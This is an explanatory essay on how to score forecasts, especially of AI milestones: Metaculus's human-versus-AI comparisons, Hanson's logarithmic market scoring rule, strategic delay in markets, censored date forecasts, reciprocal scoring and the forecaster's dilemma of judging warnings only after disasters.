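Competitions between people and AI systems have another reason to use spot scores. Time-averaged scores, which the Metaculus Cup uses, favour whoever reacts to news fastest, and AI agents can follow the news around the clock. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup in August 2026, including first. One agent had watched Vatican newsletters for changes to the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville, who works with the company behind that agent, thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best humans but calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

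Metaculus runs its stricter comparison in a separate series, now called FutureEval. At its launch in July 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the final forecast counted. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each, and the AI systems answered during the last 90 minutes. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems and compared both sides' standing forecasts at the close.

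For a Yes-or-No question, the head-to-head score is the relative log score, ln(p ÷ b), multiplied by 100, where the benchmark b is the professionals' probability. The score counts only questions both sides answered, so an AI system that enters late isn't penalised for the ones it missed. Metaculus wanted to recognise a superhuman system even if it joined a month late. During the first season, Metaculus also proposed giving repeated questions less weight (½ the second time a question is asked and ⅓ the third), partly because entrants can look up what others said the first time.

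The professionals have won all six published comparisons, but their lead has almost disappeared. It was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, which is like giving the true answer 61% when the AI team gives it 50%. The lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported a lead of 0.26 points for the summer season. Neither of these last two leads was statistically significant.

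Both sides answer at nearly the same time, so later news gives neither side much of an advantage in these results. But the results don't show who would have seen an event coming first. FutureEval doesn't require entrants to update their forecasts, so it can't measure how well they revise them over months (another Metaculus series, Market Pulse, does require updates). The horizons are also short. All the spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and an AI system that forecasts those well could still be poor at forecasting what will happen by 2030.

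A tournament can also score only the forecasts people hold on a single early date. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, with questions on AI, politics and culture, Metaculus took a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January. Only those forecasts counted towards the contest's rankings and its $10,000 in prizes, though people could keep updating all year for the site's other leaderboards. Later news couldn't improve anyone's contest score, and the longest questions test foresight over many months. To measure how accuracy changes with the horizon, an organiser could take further snapshots in April, July and October and score each one separately.

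### Paying people to move a price

A prediction market deals with the date of a forecast in another way. In the usual kind, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson designed a version in which traders don't need to find each other. In Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor posts a starting probability and anyone may change it at any time. Whoever changes it from p to q receives

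b × ln(q ÷ p)

if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes. This is the relative log score used to compare forecasters with a same-day crowd, except that the benchmark is the price the trader found on arrival.

Suppose b is $100 and the sponsor starts at 20%. Three traders then move the price in turn, each to what they honestly believe.

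| Trader | Move | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit, by the trader's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 50% | +$92 | −$47 | $22 |
| Second | 50% to 80% | +$47 | −$92 | $19 |
| Third | 80% to 95% | +$17 | −$139 | $9 |

If the event happens, the three payments add up to $156, the same amount the sponsor would have paid one person for moving the price straight from 20% to 95%. The intermediate prices cancel out, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. For a Yes-or-No question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.

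The rule rewards speed, even though its formula doesn't include time. If two people have the same news, the first to trade takes the whole profit, because the price already reflects the news by the time the second can trade. Copying the crowd's forecast earns nothing, because it leaves the price unchanged.

The market pays for the size of the correction, so a trader acting on late rumours can earn more than one who had an early insight. Imagine such a market on an AI solution to a Millennium problem, again setting aside the Clay institute's rules. A forecaster who moved the price from 20.4% to 40% in autumn 2025 would have made $67 from the September 2026 proof. If nobody else had traded in the meantime, a latecomer who heard the rumours and moved the price from 40% to 95% two days before the proof would have made $87. This suits a sponsor who wants news quickly, but as a ranking of skill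 it has the same fault as an ordinary score.

### Why real markets pay less for early information

#### Money out of reach for years

Suppose a five-year contract trades at 20 cents and a trader believes the event has a 24% chance. The expected gain from buying is 20%, but over five years that is only 3.7% a year. If savings pay 4%, the trader does better to save the money than to buy the contract and push its price up.

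The problem is worse for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years. A contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen has an expected payout of 99 cents, but is worth only 81 cents today to a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If such a trader plans to hold the contract to the end, they have no reason to bet against the event until the price of a $1 bet on it passes 19 cents. With three weeks left, that threshold is about 1.2 cents. A market can therefore show 15% for a distant AI disaster that every trader thinks is nearly impossible, which makes its price a poor benchmark for early warnings.

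Traders can get their money back sooner by selling once others agree with them, but they can't know when that will happen. Paying interest on the stakes would remove the problem. Some markets instead lend traders part of their stake. According to *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, the incentive then depends very heavily on how much of the stake the loan returns.

#### Thin trading

A trader in an ordinary market also needs someone to take the other side of the trade, and a sensible seller will wonder what a well-informed buyer knows. Economists have shown that perfectly rational traders won't trade at all if they start from the same beliefs and can only win each other's money. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) cites this result as a reason for the sponsor's subsidy.

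Hanson's rule can work with only one trader. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, notes that it works like a simple scoring rule when there are few traders and like an automatic dealer when there are many. But a small subsidy pays for little research. If b is $10, the first trader in the example expects to make $2.23, which hardly pays for an afternoon of reading about AI chips. A small subsidy also makes the price easy to manipulate, because with the same b, moving it from 20% to 50% can cost a trader at most $4.70.

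#### Holding back and bluffing

A trader who can trade more than once may earn more by keeping quiet at first. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which people try to predict a number x from clues. Each clue is equally likely to be x plus an unknown error or x minus the same error. One clue doesn't reveal x, but the average of two different clues does.

An expert gets a private clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and everyone learns x on Wednesday. If the expert trades on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue will differ from Sunday's, and then the whole market can work out x before the expert trades again. If the expert stays silent, nobody else can know x on Monday. By Tuesday the expert has seen all three clues, which are the same only a quarter of the time. The expert therefore has a 75%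 chance of being the one to announce x, and under the log score the reward for this is large enough to make staying silent worthwhile.

Whether a trader earns more by waiting depends on how the traders' information combines. Suppose Alice can trade before or after Bob, and b is again $100. In the first case, each has heard a rumour about whether a laboratory's finished model has passed a test. The probability that it passed starts at 50%, and each rumour has an independent 80% chance of being right. In the second case, a milestone will happen only if new chips arrive on time and a new training method works. Each of these has an independent 50% chance of happening, and Alice knows about the chips while Bob knows about the method.

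| | Alice's expected profit if she trades first | If Bob trades first |
|---|---|---|
| Two rumours about the same result | $19.30 | $12.60 |
| Two conditions that must both hold | $21.60 | $34.70 |

In the rumours example, Alice should trade quickly because Bob's trade gives away part of what she knows. Bob's news makes hers more valuable in the example with two conditions. Knowing that the chips will arrive only raises the probability from 25% to 50% on its own, but raises it to 100% once Bob has shown that the method works.

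Chen and colleagues proved general versions of both results for Hanson's rule. If traders' clues are independent once the true answer is fixed, like the two rumours, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly and immediately. If the clues are independent to begin with and jointly produce the outcome, as votes produce an election result, trading honestly right away is not an equilibrium. Traders may then hold back, or bluff by betting against their own information to mislead others and profit from the mistake later.

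Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended this to any proper score. Traders rush to reveal information when each piece is worth less to someone who already has the others, and delay as long as the rules allow when each piece is worth more. Ban found that when traders' clues are normally distributed, a market based on the log score encourages prompt honesty as long as the clues aren't too closely correlated, but one based on the Brier score never does if people can trade repeatedly.

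Forecasts of AI milestones probably involve both kinds of information. Several people may hear about the same test result, while knowledge of chips, funding and algorithms is spread across different people and is most valuable when combined. But these results apply to ideal traders who know exactly how their information relates to everyone else's. A real trader who waits risks losing the whole profit to someone with the same news. Chen and colleagues also describe the evidence on price manipulation in actual markets as mixed.

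The usual remedy is to reward later trades less. In the example of the two conditions, Alice would no longer gain by staying silent if her later trade earned less than 62% of the normal amount. The version that Chen and colleagues analysed reduces bluffing but doesn't eliminate it. Ban's version multiplies each forecast's score by a factor that depends on when the trader made it. Under mild conditions, traders then do best by reporting honestly and promptly. Ban's version fails only where the clues have an exact relationship once the answer is known, as in the Sunday example.

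Ban also considered paying everyone according to the final price, which removes the motive to mislead but also pays people who have no information. Discounting pays less for news that nobody could have had sooner, so a discount steep enough to make an insider speak in January would also shrink the reward for reporting a surprise in December.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Days before the first forecast | Who gains by waiting | Does copying the crowd pay? |
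|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open's average Brier score | Left out | Nearly everyone | Yes |
| Metaculus Baseline score | 0, the same as a 50% forecast | Nobody, on average | Yes |
| Metaculus Peer score | 0, the same as average accuracy | People who expect to start below average | Yes, by about 15 points a question |
| Metaculus tournaments before March 2024 | 0, with lower coverage | Only people who expect to start far below the median | A little: the score is about 0, but coverage still earns a share of the prizes |
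| Spot score | Irrelevant | Everyone, until the chosen moment | Only if the crowd's forecast is visible |
| Hanson's market rule | Irrelevant | Traders whose information gains value from other people's | No |

In all these schemes, "early" means soon after the organiser opened the question. A Metaculus forecaster can have 100% coverage on a question that opens six weeks before its deadline. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the olympiad gold medal in November 2021, but neither would have earned anything for it in a tournament where the question first opened in 2025.

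## How can forecasts of a date be scored before the event happens?

Many early forecasts about AI appeared outside tournaments, and they often name a date. A common form is a median year for human-level AI, the year by which the forecaster thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived. The median is the midpoint of a distribution, a set of probabilities spread over all the dates on which the event could happen. A scorer who has the whole distribution can start judging it long before the event.

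Suppose that at the start of 2022 Sam and Lena forecast when an AI system will reach some milestone, and Sam expects it sooner.

| | Chance in each year, 2022–2026 | Chance in each later year | Total by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 8% | 8% until 2033, then 4% in 2034 | 40% |
| Lena | 1% | 5% until 2045 | 5% |

If the milestone arrives in 2027, each forecaster's log score is the natural log of the probability they gave to that year, so Sam gets ln 0.08 = −2.53 and Lena gets ln 0.05 = −3.00. (If a forecast is a smooth curve instead of yearly figures, the scorer uses the curve's height at the date of the event.) The log score gives no credit for near misses, so Lena would get −3.00 whether her other 95% was on 2028 or on 2045. If the milestone arrived in 2040, a year to which Sam gave zero probability, Sam's score would be minus infinity.

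The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does take account of distance. With yearly figures it is

CRPS = Σ (F(s) − o(s))²,

where F(s) is the probability of the event by the end of year s, and o(s) is 0 for years before the event and 1 from then on. For a milestone in 2027, Sam scores 1.1 and Lena 5.3, and lower is better. Lena does much worse because so much of the forecast was on the 2030s and 2040s. Someone who names a single year with complete certainty scores the number of years by which it was wrong.

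Each term in the sum is a Brier score for one deadline, so a single date forecast contains predictions at many horizons. Sam's covers horizons from one to 13 years. A reviewer who wants to know how accuracy changes with the horizon should report each term as well as the total.

### When nothing has happened yet

If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, we know only that its date is later, which statisticians call censoring. A scorer can then judge only how much probability Sam and Lena put on the years that have passed. Some forecasters call this partial resolution. Each forecaster's log score so far is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the milestone not arriving by the end of 2026.

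| | Sam | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of 2022 | ln 0.92 = −0.08 | ln 0.99 = −0.01 |
| Nothing by the end of 2024 | ln 0.76 = −0.27 | ln 0.97 = −0.03 |
| Nothing by the end of 2026 | ln 0.60 = −0.51 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 |
| Milestone in 2027 | ln 0.08 = −2.53 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |

Lena leads every year until the milestone arrives, and then Sam overtakes her. The same would happen with any pair like them, because until the event happens, forecasters lose points for any probability they put on dates that have passed. The forecaster with the longer timeline is therefore ahead during that time, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score of zero.

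Lena's lead is weak evidence that she is the better forecaster. A person who trusted the two equally in 2022 should now give Lena a weight of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If the milestone had arrived by the end of 2026, the odds would have moved to eight to one in Sam's favour. A forecaster with a long timeline gains a little each time a date passes without the milestone, but risks losing a lot if it arrives early. Even if the true chance of a milestone by 2026 was 40%, as Sam said, Lena would be ahead six times out of ten.

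The score is still proper if the scorer chose the end of 2026 in advance. If the milestone has a true 40% chance of arriving by then, Sam's average log score on whether it does is −0.67 and Lena's is −1.23. The problem arises when the scorer looks only at questions that are still open, because forecasters like Sam have had no chance to win on those.

The log score also lets us compare an early forecaster with a later one over the years they both covered. Suppose Mira joined at the start of 2025 and gave the milestone a 15% chance in 2025–2026. Sam had left 76% for the years after 2024 and 60% for the years after 2026, which implies a 21% chance in 2025–2026 if the milestone had not happened before 2025. If it doesn't happen in those two years, Sam scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.76) = −0.24 and Mira scores ln 0.85 = −0.16. This comparison leaves out the points Sam lost for 2022–2024, which Mira never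 had to forecast. But Mira had three more years of news, so a fair comparison still needs same-day benchmarks.

### Scores that survive a fixed cut-off

Weather services often meet censoring. A seven-day river forecast, for example, gives no start time for a flood that begins on day nine. Taggart and colleagues worked out which scores remain sound when everyone's information stops at the same fixed time. For a forecast given as a distribution, the scorer adds up the CRPS only for deadlines before the cut-off. The log score works as usual if the event comes before the cut-off. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the forecast probability that the event would not happen by the cut-off.

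Both versions stay proper for the part of the distribution before the cut-off, but the score doesn't depend on how a forecaster spreads probability over later dates. With a cut-off in 2030, for example, a forecaster who moves probability from 2040 to 2090 gets the same score.

Their simulation of product failures, in which the five forecasters differed in how many of the three waiting times they knew, also shows how cruder methods fail. All the scores below are versions of the CRPS, measured in months.

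| Forecaster | All failures | Only products that failed by month 4 | Cut-off at month 6 | Cut-off at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew no waiting times | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Knew the first | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knew the first two | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Knew the first two, expected failures too soon | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Knew the first two, expected failures too late | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

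The forecaster who knew the first two waiting times and made no mistakes should score best, and does with either cut-off. But among the 21% of products that failed in the first four months, the forecaster who expected failures too soon scores best. Reviewing only the AI milestones that have already happened similarly favors people who expected everything early. The bias on questions that are still open is the opposite.

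Another method scores the whole distribution if the event has happened, and only the part up to the cut-off if it hasn't. Probability placed after the cut-off can then worsen a forecaster's score but never improve it, so forecasters gain by moving that probability earlier, to the cut-off. Medical researchers have used a score of this kind. With a two-month cut-off, it too gave a better score to the forecaster who expected failures too soon than to the faultless one, by 0.005 to 0.007.

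Even a sound score can rank forecasters differently at different cut-offs. At month 6, the well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beats the one who knew only the first waiting time, but loses at month 12 because the scorer has by then seen more of the error caused by expecting failures too late. For AI timelines that stretch over decades, it would be sensible to report scores at several cut-offs and treat the earliest as provisional.

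Taggart and colleagues also applied the method to two systems that forecast floods in an Australian river catchment. Over 81% of the time, the river didn't reach even minor flood level within the seven days. After 665 rounds of forecasts at eight places, one system was still clearly better at predicting when minor floods would start, with an average score of 3.29 hours against 3.74. So enough censored data can show which forecaster is better, but AI forecasters have far fewer than 665 rounds.

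#### Medians, ranges and means

A scorer who has only a median can measure the gap between the median and the actual date, counting either date as the cut-off if it falls later. If the cut-off is the end of 2026 and the event hasn't happened by then, a median at the end of 2024 has an error of two years so far. Medians of 2029 and 2060 both have an error of zero, so the scorer can't yet tell which is more accurate.

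The same applies to any other percentile. In the simulation, the two least-informed forecasters each gave a date by which they were 90% sure of a failure. Both dates were after month 6 in about 97% of cases. With a cut-off at month 6, even 10,000 products were too few to tell these forecasts apart, though 500,000 were enough.

Ranges can also be scored if their ends are percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 to 2035 as the middle half of the distribution. The score is a quarter of the range's width plus any distance by which the event falls outside it. An event in 2037 scores 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4. If the cut-off is 2030 and the event hasn't happened, the range shrinks to 2027–2030 and the score is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

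Mean dates, however, have no sound score under a fixed cut-off, because they depend on how far past the cut-off the event might happen. Taggart and colleagues prove this from cases like the following. Two forecasters both put 90% on an event happening in year 5. One puts the other 10% on year 12, for a mean of 5.7 years, and the other puts it on year 40, for a mean of 8.5. If the cut-off is year 10, they give the same probabilities to everything the scorer can observe, so no score can make 5.7 the best answer for one and 8.5 the best answer for the other.

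So it matters whether people who say they "expect" human-level AI in a certain year are giving a mean or a median. When forecasters gave mean dates and were scored by the size of the error, the one who expected failures too soon came first, with an error of 0.706 against 0.729, even after every product had failed. When they gave medians, the faultless forecaster won.

### Which AI forecasts have a fixed cut-off?

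The method suits forecasts with a deadline set in advance, such as those of an olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025 and LEAP's forecasts for 2030. Researchers could also collect forecasters' median years for human-level AI now and commit to scoring them at the end of 2030, whatever has happened by then.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that cut-offs can vary between questions if their timing is unrelated to the event after the scorer accounts for known differences between questions. A cut-off that occurs because a website loses its funding might meet this condition, but a review prompted by a breakthrough doesn't, because the event influenced the cut-off. The paper proposes cutting off the forecast in the same way as the data and then scoring it.

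Scores need an adjustment when cut-offs vary. Suppose a website stops following some questions at random, and a question it still follows in late 2025 has an 80% chance of being followed to the end of 2026. For the 2026 deadline, a milestone that happened in late 2025 should count for only 0.8, because one that didn't happen had only an 80% chance of staying in the data. Without the adjustment, the sample would contain too many successes. Time averages need the same balance between Yes and No, and they get it from weights fixed in advance.

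Jonkers and colleagues found that scores that fill in the unseen years with the forecaster's own probabilities can rank a worse forecast above the true distribution.

These methods only work if people agree on whether the event has happened. "Human-level AI" has no official date of arrival, so one reviewer may treat a forecast as censored while another treats it as settled. Indirect evidence, such as whether progress is keeping pace with the scenario *AI 2027*, can help evaluate a forecast sooner, but it tests the forecaster's account of the path to the event, not the predicted date.

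### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Some questions will resolve too late to reward anyone, or in circumstances where a reward is useless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether their firm will go bankrupt. The firm can pay for accuracy only if it survives, so the employee earns the most by answering 0%, whatever they believe. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem.

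*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth.

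Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing doesn't guarantee careful research. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work. But if everybody knows that one of them always does careful research, and that careful research leads to the same answer, the others have to do the research too. This is why the method needs forecasters with a reputation for careful research.

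#### What the tests found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, about 25 days ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, and another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. In the table, zero is the control group's average error, and lower numbers are better.

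| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring produced clearly better forecasts than no incentive. It did as well as paying for accuracy on central forecasts, but slightly worse on the full set of percentiles (p = 0.03).

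The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than an AI tournament would. As Lehmann points out, participants had to predict the forecasts of a panel they probably regarded as much better than themselves, instead of those of another group like their own. Their best guess about the panel's forecasts was then close to their best guess about the truth. This would not be the case for AI experts who think superforecasters misunderstand the subject. The questions also resolved within a month, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2050.

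Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the underlying forecasts were too low. The median forecast of deaths was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September.

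Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%.

The evidence on related methods is mixed. According to Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on unlikely events as much as scoring them with the Brier score did. But in an earlier experiment, people who played a simple agreement game many times soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend them yet and that scoring against the truth is better whenever possible.

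#### The early dissenter

The most serious objection to using reciprocal scoring for AI forecasts is that it rewards consensus. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of winning by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows that the pull towards common opinion is a general feature of paying for agreement. Suppose two forecasters start by giving an event a 20% chance, and each gets an independent private clue that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose clue points to Yes should now believe 50%. The other forecaster's clue is equally likely to point to Yes or No, so if they are honest, they will report either 50% or about 6%. The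 first forecaster therefore gets the highest expected payment by reporting the average, 28%, instead of the 50% they believe.

If the 2022 tournament had penalised olympiad forecasts by their squared distance from the superforecasters' median of 2.3%, someone who believed 20% would have lost 0.031 by saying so and nothing by copying the median. The gold medal in 2025 wouldn't have changed either penalty.

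The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Its superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while its AI experts gave 3%, so the answer that earns a forecaster the most depends heavily on which group they have to predict. We can't yet say much about which group forecasts better, because only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them.

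Karger and colleagues recognise the problem of private information and recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that all of them miss it. But on average only five will find it, and because the payment depends on the team's median, those five must persuade most of the others before the median moves much. That may be easy with a newly translated article, but it is much harder with an unpopular judgement about where AI is heading.

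Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is some evidence of accuracy. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen for this skill can come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want to use measures of it alongside ordinary accuracy scores. But someone who predicts the crowd's forecasts well won't necessarily notice when the crowd is wrong.

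#### Scoring against a later forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues propose comparing people's forecasts with those of someone who knows more. In the example with two clues, a forecaster who had seen dozens would almost know the answer, so would say nearly 100% half the time and nearly 0% the other half. These forecasts average 50%, so the honest report again scores best.

In one market design, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. It pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else for moving the forecast towards the final one. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium if the forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have clues that are independent once the answer is fixed.

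A market that closes within a week ends too soon to show that a forecaster was right if their view takes three years to catch on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses a reader's suggestion of a chain of markets, in which today's traders predict the market price in five years, traders at that point predict the price five years later, and so on until the event. Each market pays out within a few years. Successive groups of traders could still repeat the same mistake for decades, but a dissenter would need to convince only the next group.

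Suppose someone said 20% in 2022 when the crowd said 2.3%, and a scorer compared both with the crowd's forecast two years later, r. The early forecaster's gain is

r × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.023) + (1 − r) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.977).

If the crowd's forecast had risen to 30% by then, the forecaster would have gained 0.51 a year or more before the event. If it had stayed at 2.3%, the forecaster would have lost 0.15 despite being closer to what eventually happened.

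## How much credit is a warning worth once false alarms count?

People usually review warnings after a disaster. They look for whoever predicted it, and seldom check how often the same person had predicted disasters that never came. Suppose that at the start of each year for ten years, someone gives a 90% chance to a financial crash within two years, and the crash comes in year ten. The forecasts from years nine and ten were right, and the other eight were false alarms, meaning warnings of an event that doesn't occur within the stated period. The average Brier score is

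(2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.65.

A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16. Choosing 20% would have required hindsight, since it is the share of forecasts that came true, but a constant 50% would also have beaten the alarmist, with a score of 0.25. But if reviewers look only at the forecasts made just before the crash, the alarmist scores 0.01 and the person who said 20% scores 0.64.

### The forecaster's dilemma

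*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem. If people review forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, and skilful forecasters are bound to look bad. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

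Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a random part with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. Another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the extremist, knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% |
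|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but scores best on both measures among the highest 5%. An outcome that high usually needs a large random push that nobody could have foreseen. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averaged only about 0.67 and the extremist's averaged 3.17, so the extremist's was closer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted it. On such days, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem to have been too low.

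The dilemma is weaker when events are easier to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome was large enough, the perfect forecaster won even among the extreme cases. The predictable part is probably not that large for rare disasters.

Reviewing a few non-events as well doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose reviewers examine every forecast of an event that happened but only a tenth of the forecasts of events that didn't. By the formula for unequal weights in time averages, someone who believes 10% gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

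0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 53%.

Reviewers can avoid this by selecting forecasts based on what people said instead of what happened. For example, they could collect every warning above 50% and count how many came true. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the damage from accidents, they can also use a version of the continuous ranked probability score that gives more weight to high thresholds but still scores every forecast, whatever the outcome. With all the weight on the region of the highest 5%, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scored 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

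The weighted scores are sound, but they don't necessarily make good forecasters easier to identify. Lerch and colleagues found that ordinary scores detected differences at least as well in most of their tests. In *Weighted scoringRules*, which describes software for calculating weighted scores, Allen (2023) argues that their advantage is in interpretation, because when a weighted score shows a difference, we know which outcomes it concerns.

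### Do people who call the big events forecast well?

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang looked for real forecasters who made extreme predictions. They used economists' predictions of inflation, interest rates and other figures, collected by the Wall Street Journal between July 2002 and July 2005. According to a Boston Globe account quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), the survey covered about 50 economists, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% above or below their average prediction.

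Economists with a better record of predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Denrell (2013). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the last period by predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

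Fang argues in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose a careful economist makes one extreme prediction in every 50 and is right half the time, while a reckless one makes ten in every 50 and is right a fifth of the time. Over 50 predictions, the careful economist averages half a hit and the reckless one averages two. If the two types are equally common, four out of five correct extreme predictions come from reckless economists, even though a careful economist's extreme prediction is much more likely to come true.

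Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. The economists' forecasts are weak evidence for so strong a claim, because they cover three years and the most striking figure describes a single analyst. They also had no probabilities attached, so an economist who saw a 20% chance of high inflation had to either predict it or say nothing, and looked reckless or blind as a result. In the example above, a reviewer who counted the misses as well as the hits could easily recognise the careful economist.

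FT Alphaville defends some warnings for what people can learn from them. It praises a 2006 speech in which the economist Nouriel Roubini explained how a collapse in house prices could spread through the financial system. It argues that even if the recession had been milder, people would have learned something from the speech about how banks depended on one another. A reviewer can give credit for that kind of reasoning, but separately from the score, because a forecaster can argue persuasively and still badly exaggerate the probability.

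### When is a false alarm worth the cost?

Average error also treats a missed disaster as no worse than a false alarm of the same size. Most people who have to act on warnings would disagree. Suppose a precaution costs C and would save L if the event happened. With a probability of p, the precaution saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when

pL > C, or p > C ÷ L.

The university that needed a 25% chance before preparing its mathematics department was following this rule. If a precaution costs $1 million and would save $100 million, the threshold is only 1%. Someone who acts on warnings of just over 1% is right to do so, even though they will see about 99 false alarms for every real event.

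The rule justifies acting on low probabilities, but not inflating them. For example, a disaster might occur in one of ten separate periods, with a precaution that costs 1 each time. An honest forecaster would say 10% every time, and an alarmist would say 90%.

| | Precaution saves 20 (threshold 5%) | Precaution saves 2 (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the honest forecaster | Acts every time, gains 10 | Never acts, gains 0 |
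| User follows the alarmist | Acts every time, gains 10 | Acts every time, loses 8 |

The alarmist's forecast doesn't help the user with a lot to lose, who would already have acted at 10%, and it leads the user with less to lose to waste money on precautions. Even when the stakes are very high, applying the rule still requires at least a rough value of p.

When warning systems can only raise an alarm or stay silent, their ranking depends on who uses them. Suppose disasters strike in 50 of 1,000 periods. A sensitive system catches 90% of the disasters but also raises an alarm in 30% of the quiet periods. A cautious one catches 50% and raises an alarm in 5% of the quiet periods.

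| | Sensitive system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters caught | 45 | 25 |
| False alarms | 285 | 47.5 |
| Net gain if a precaution costs 1 and saves 5 | −105 | 52.5 |
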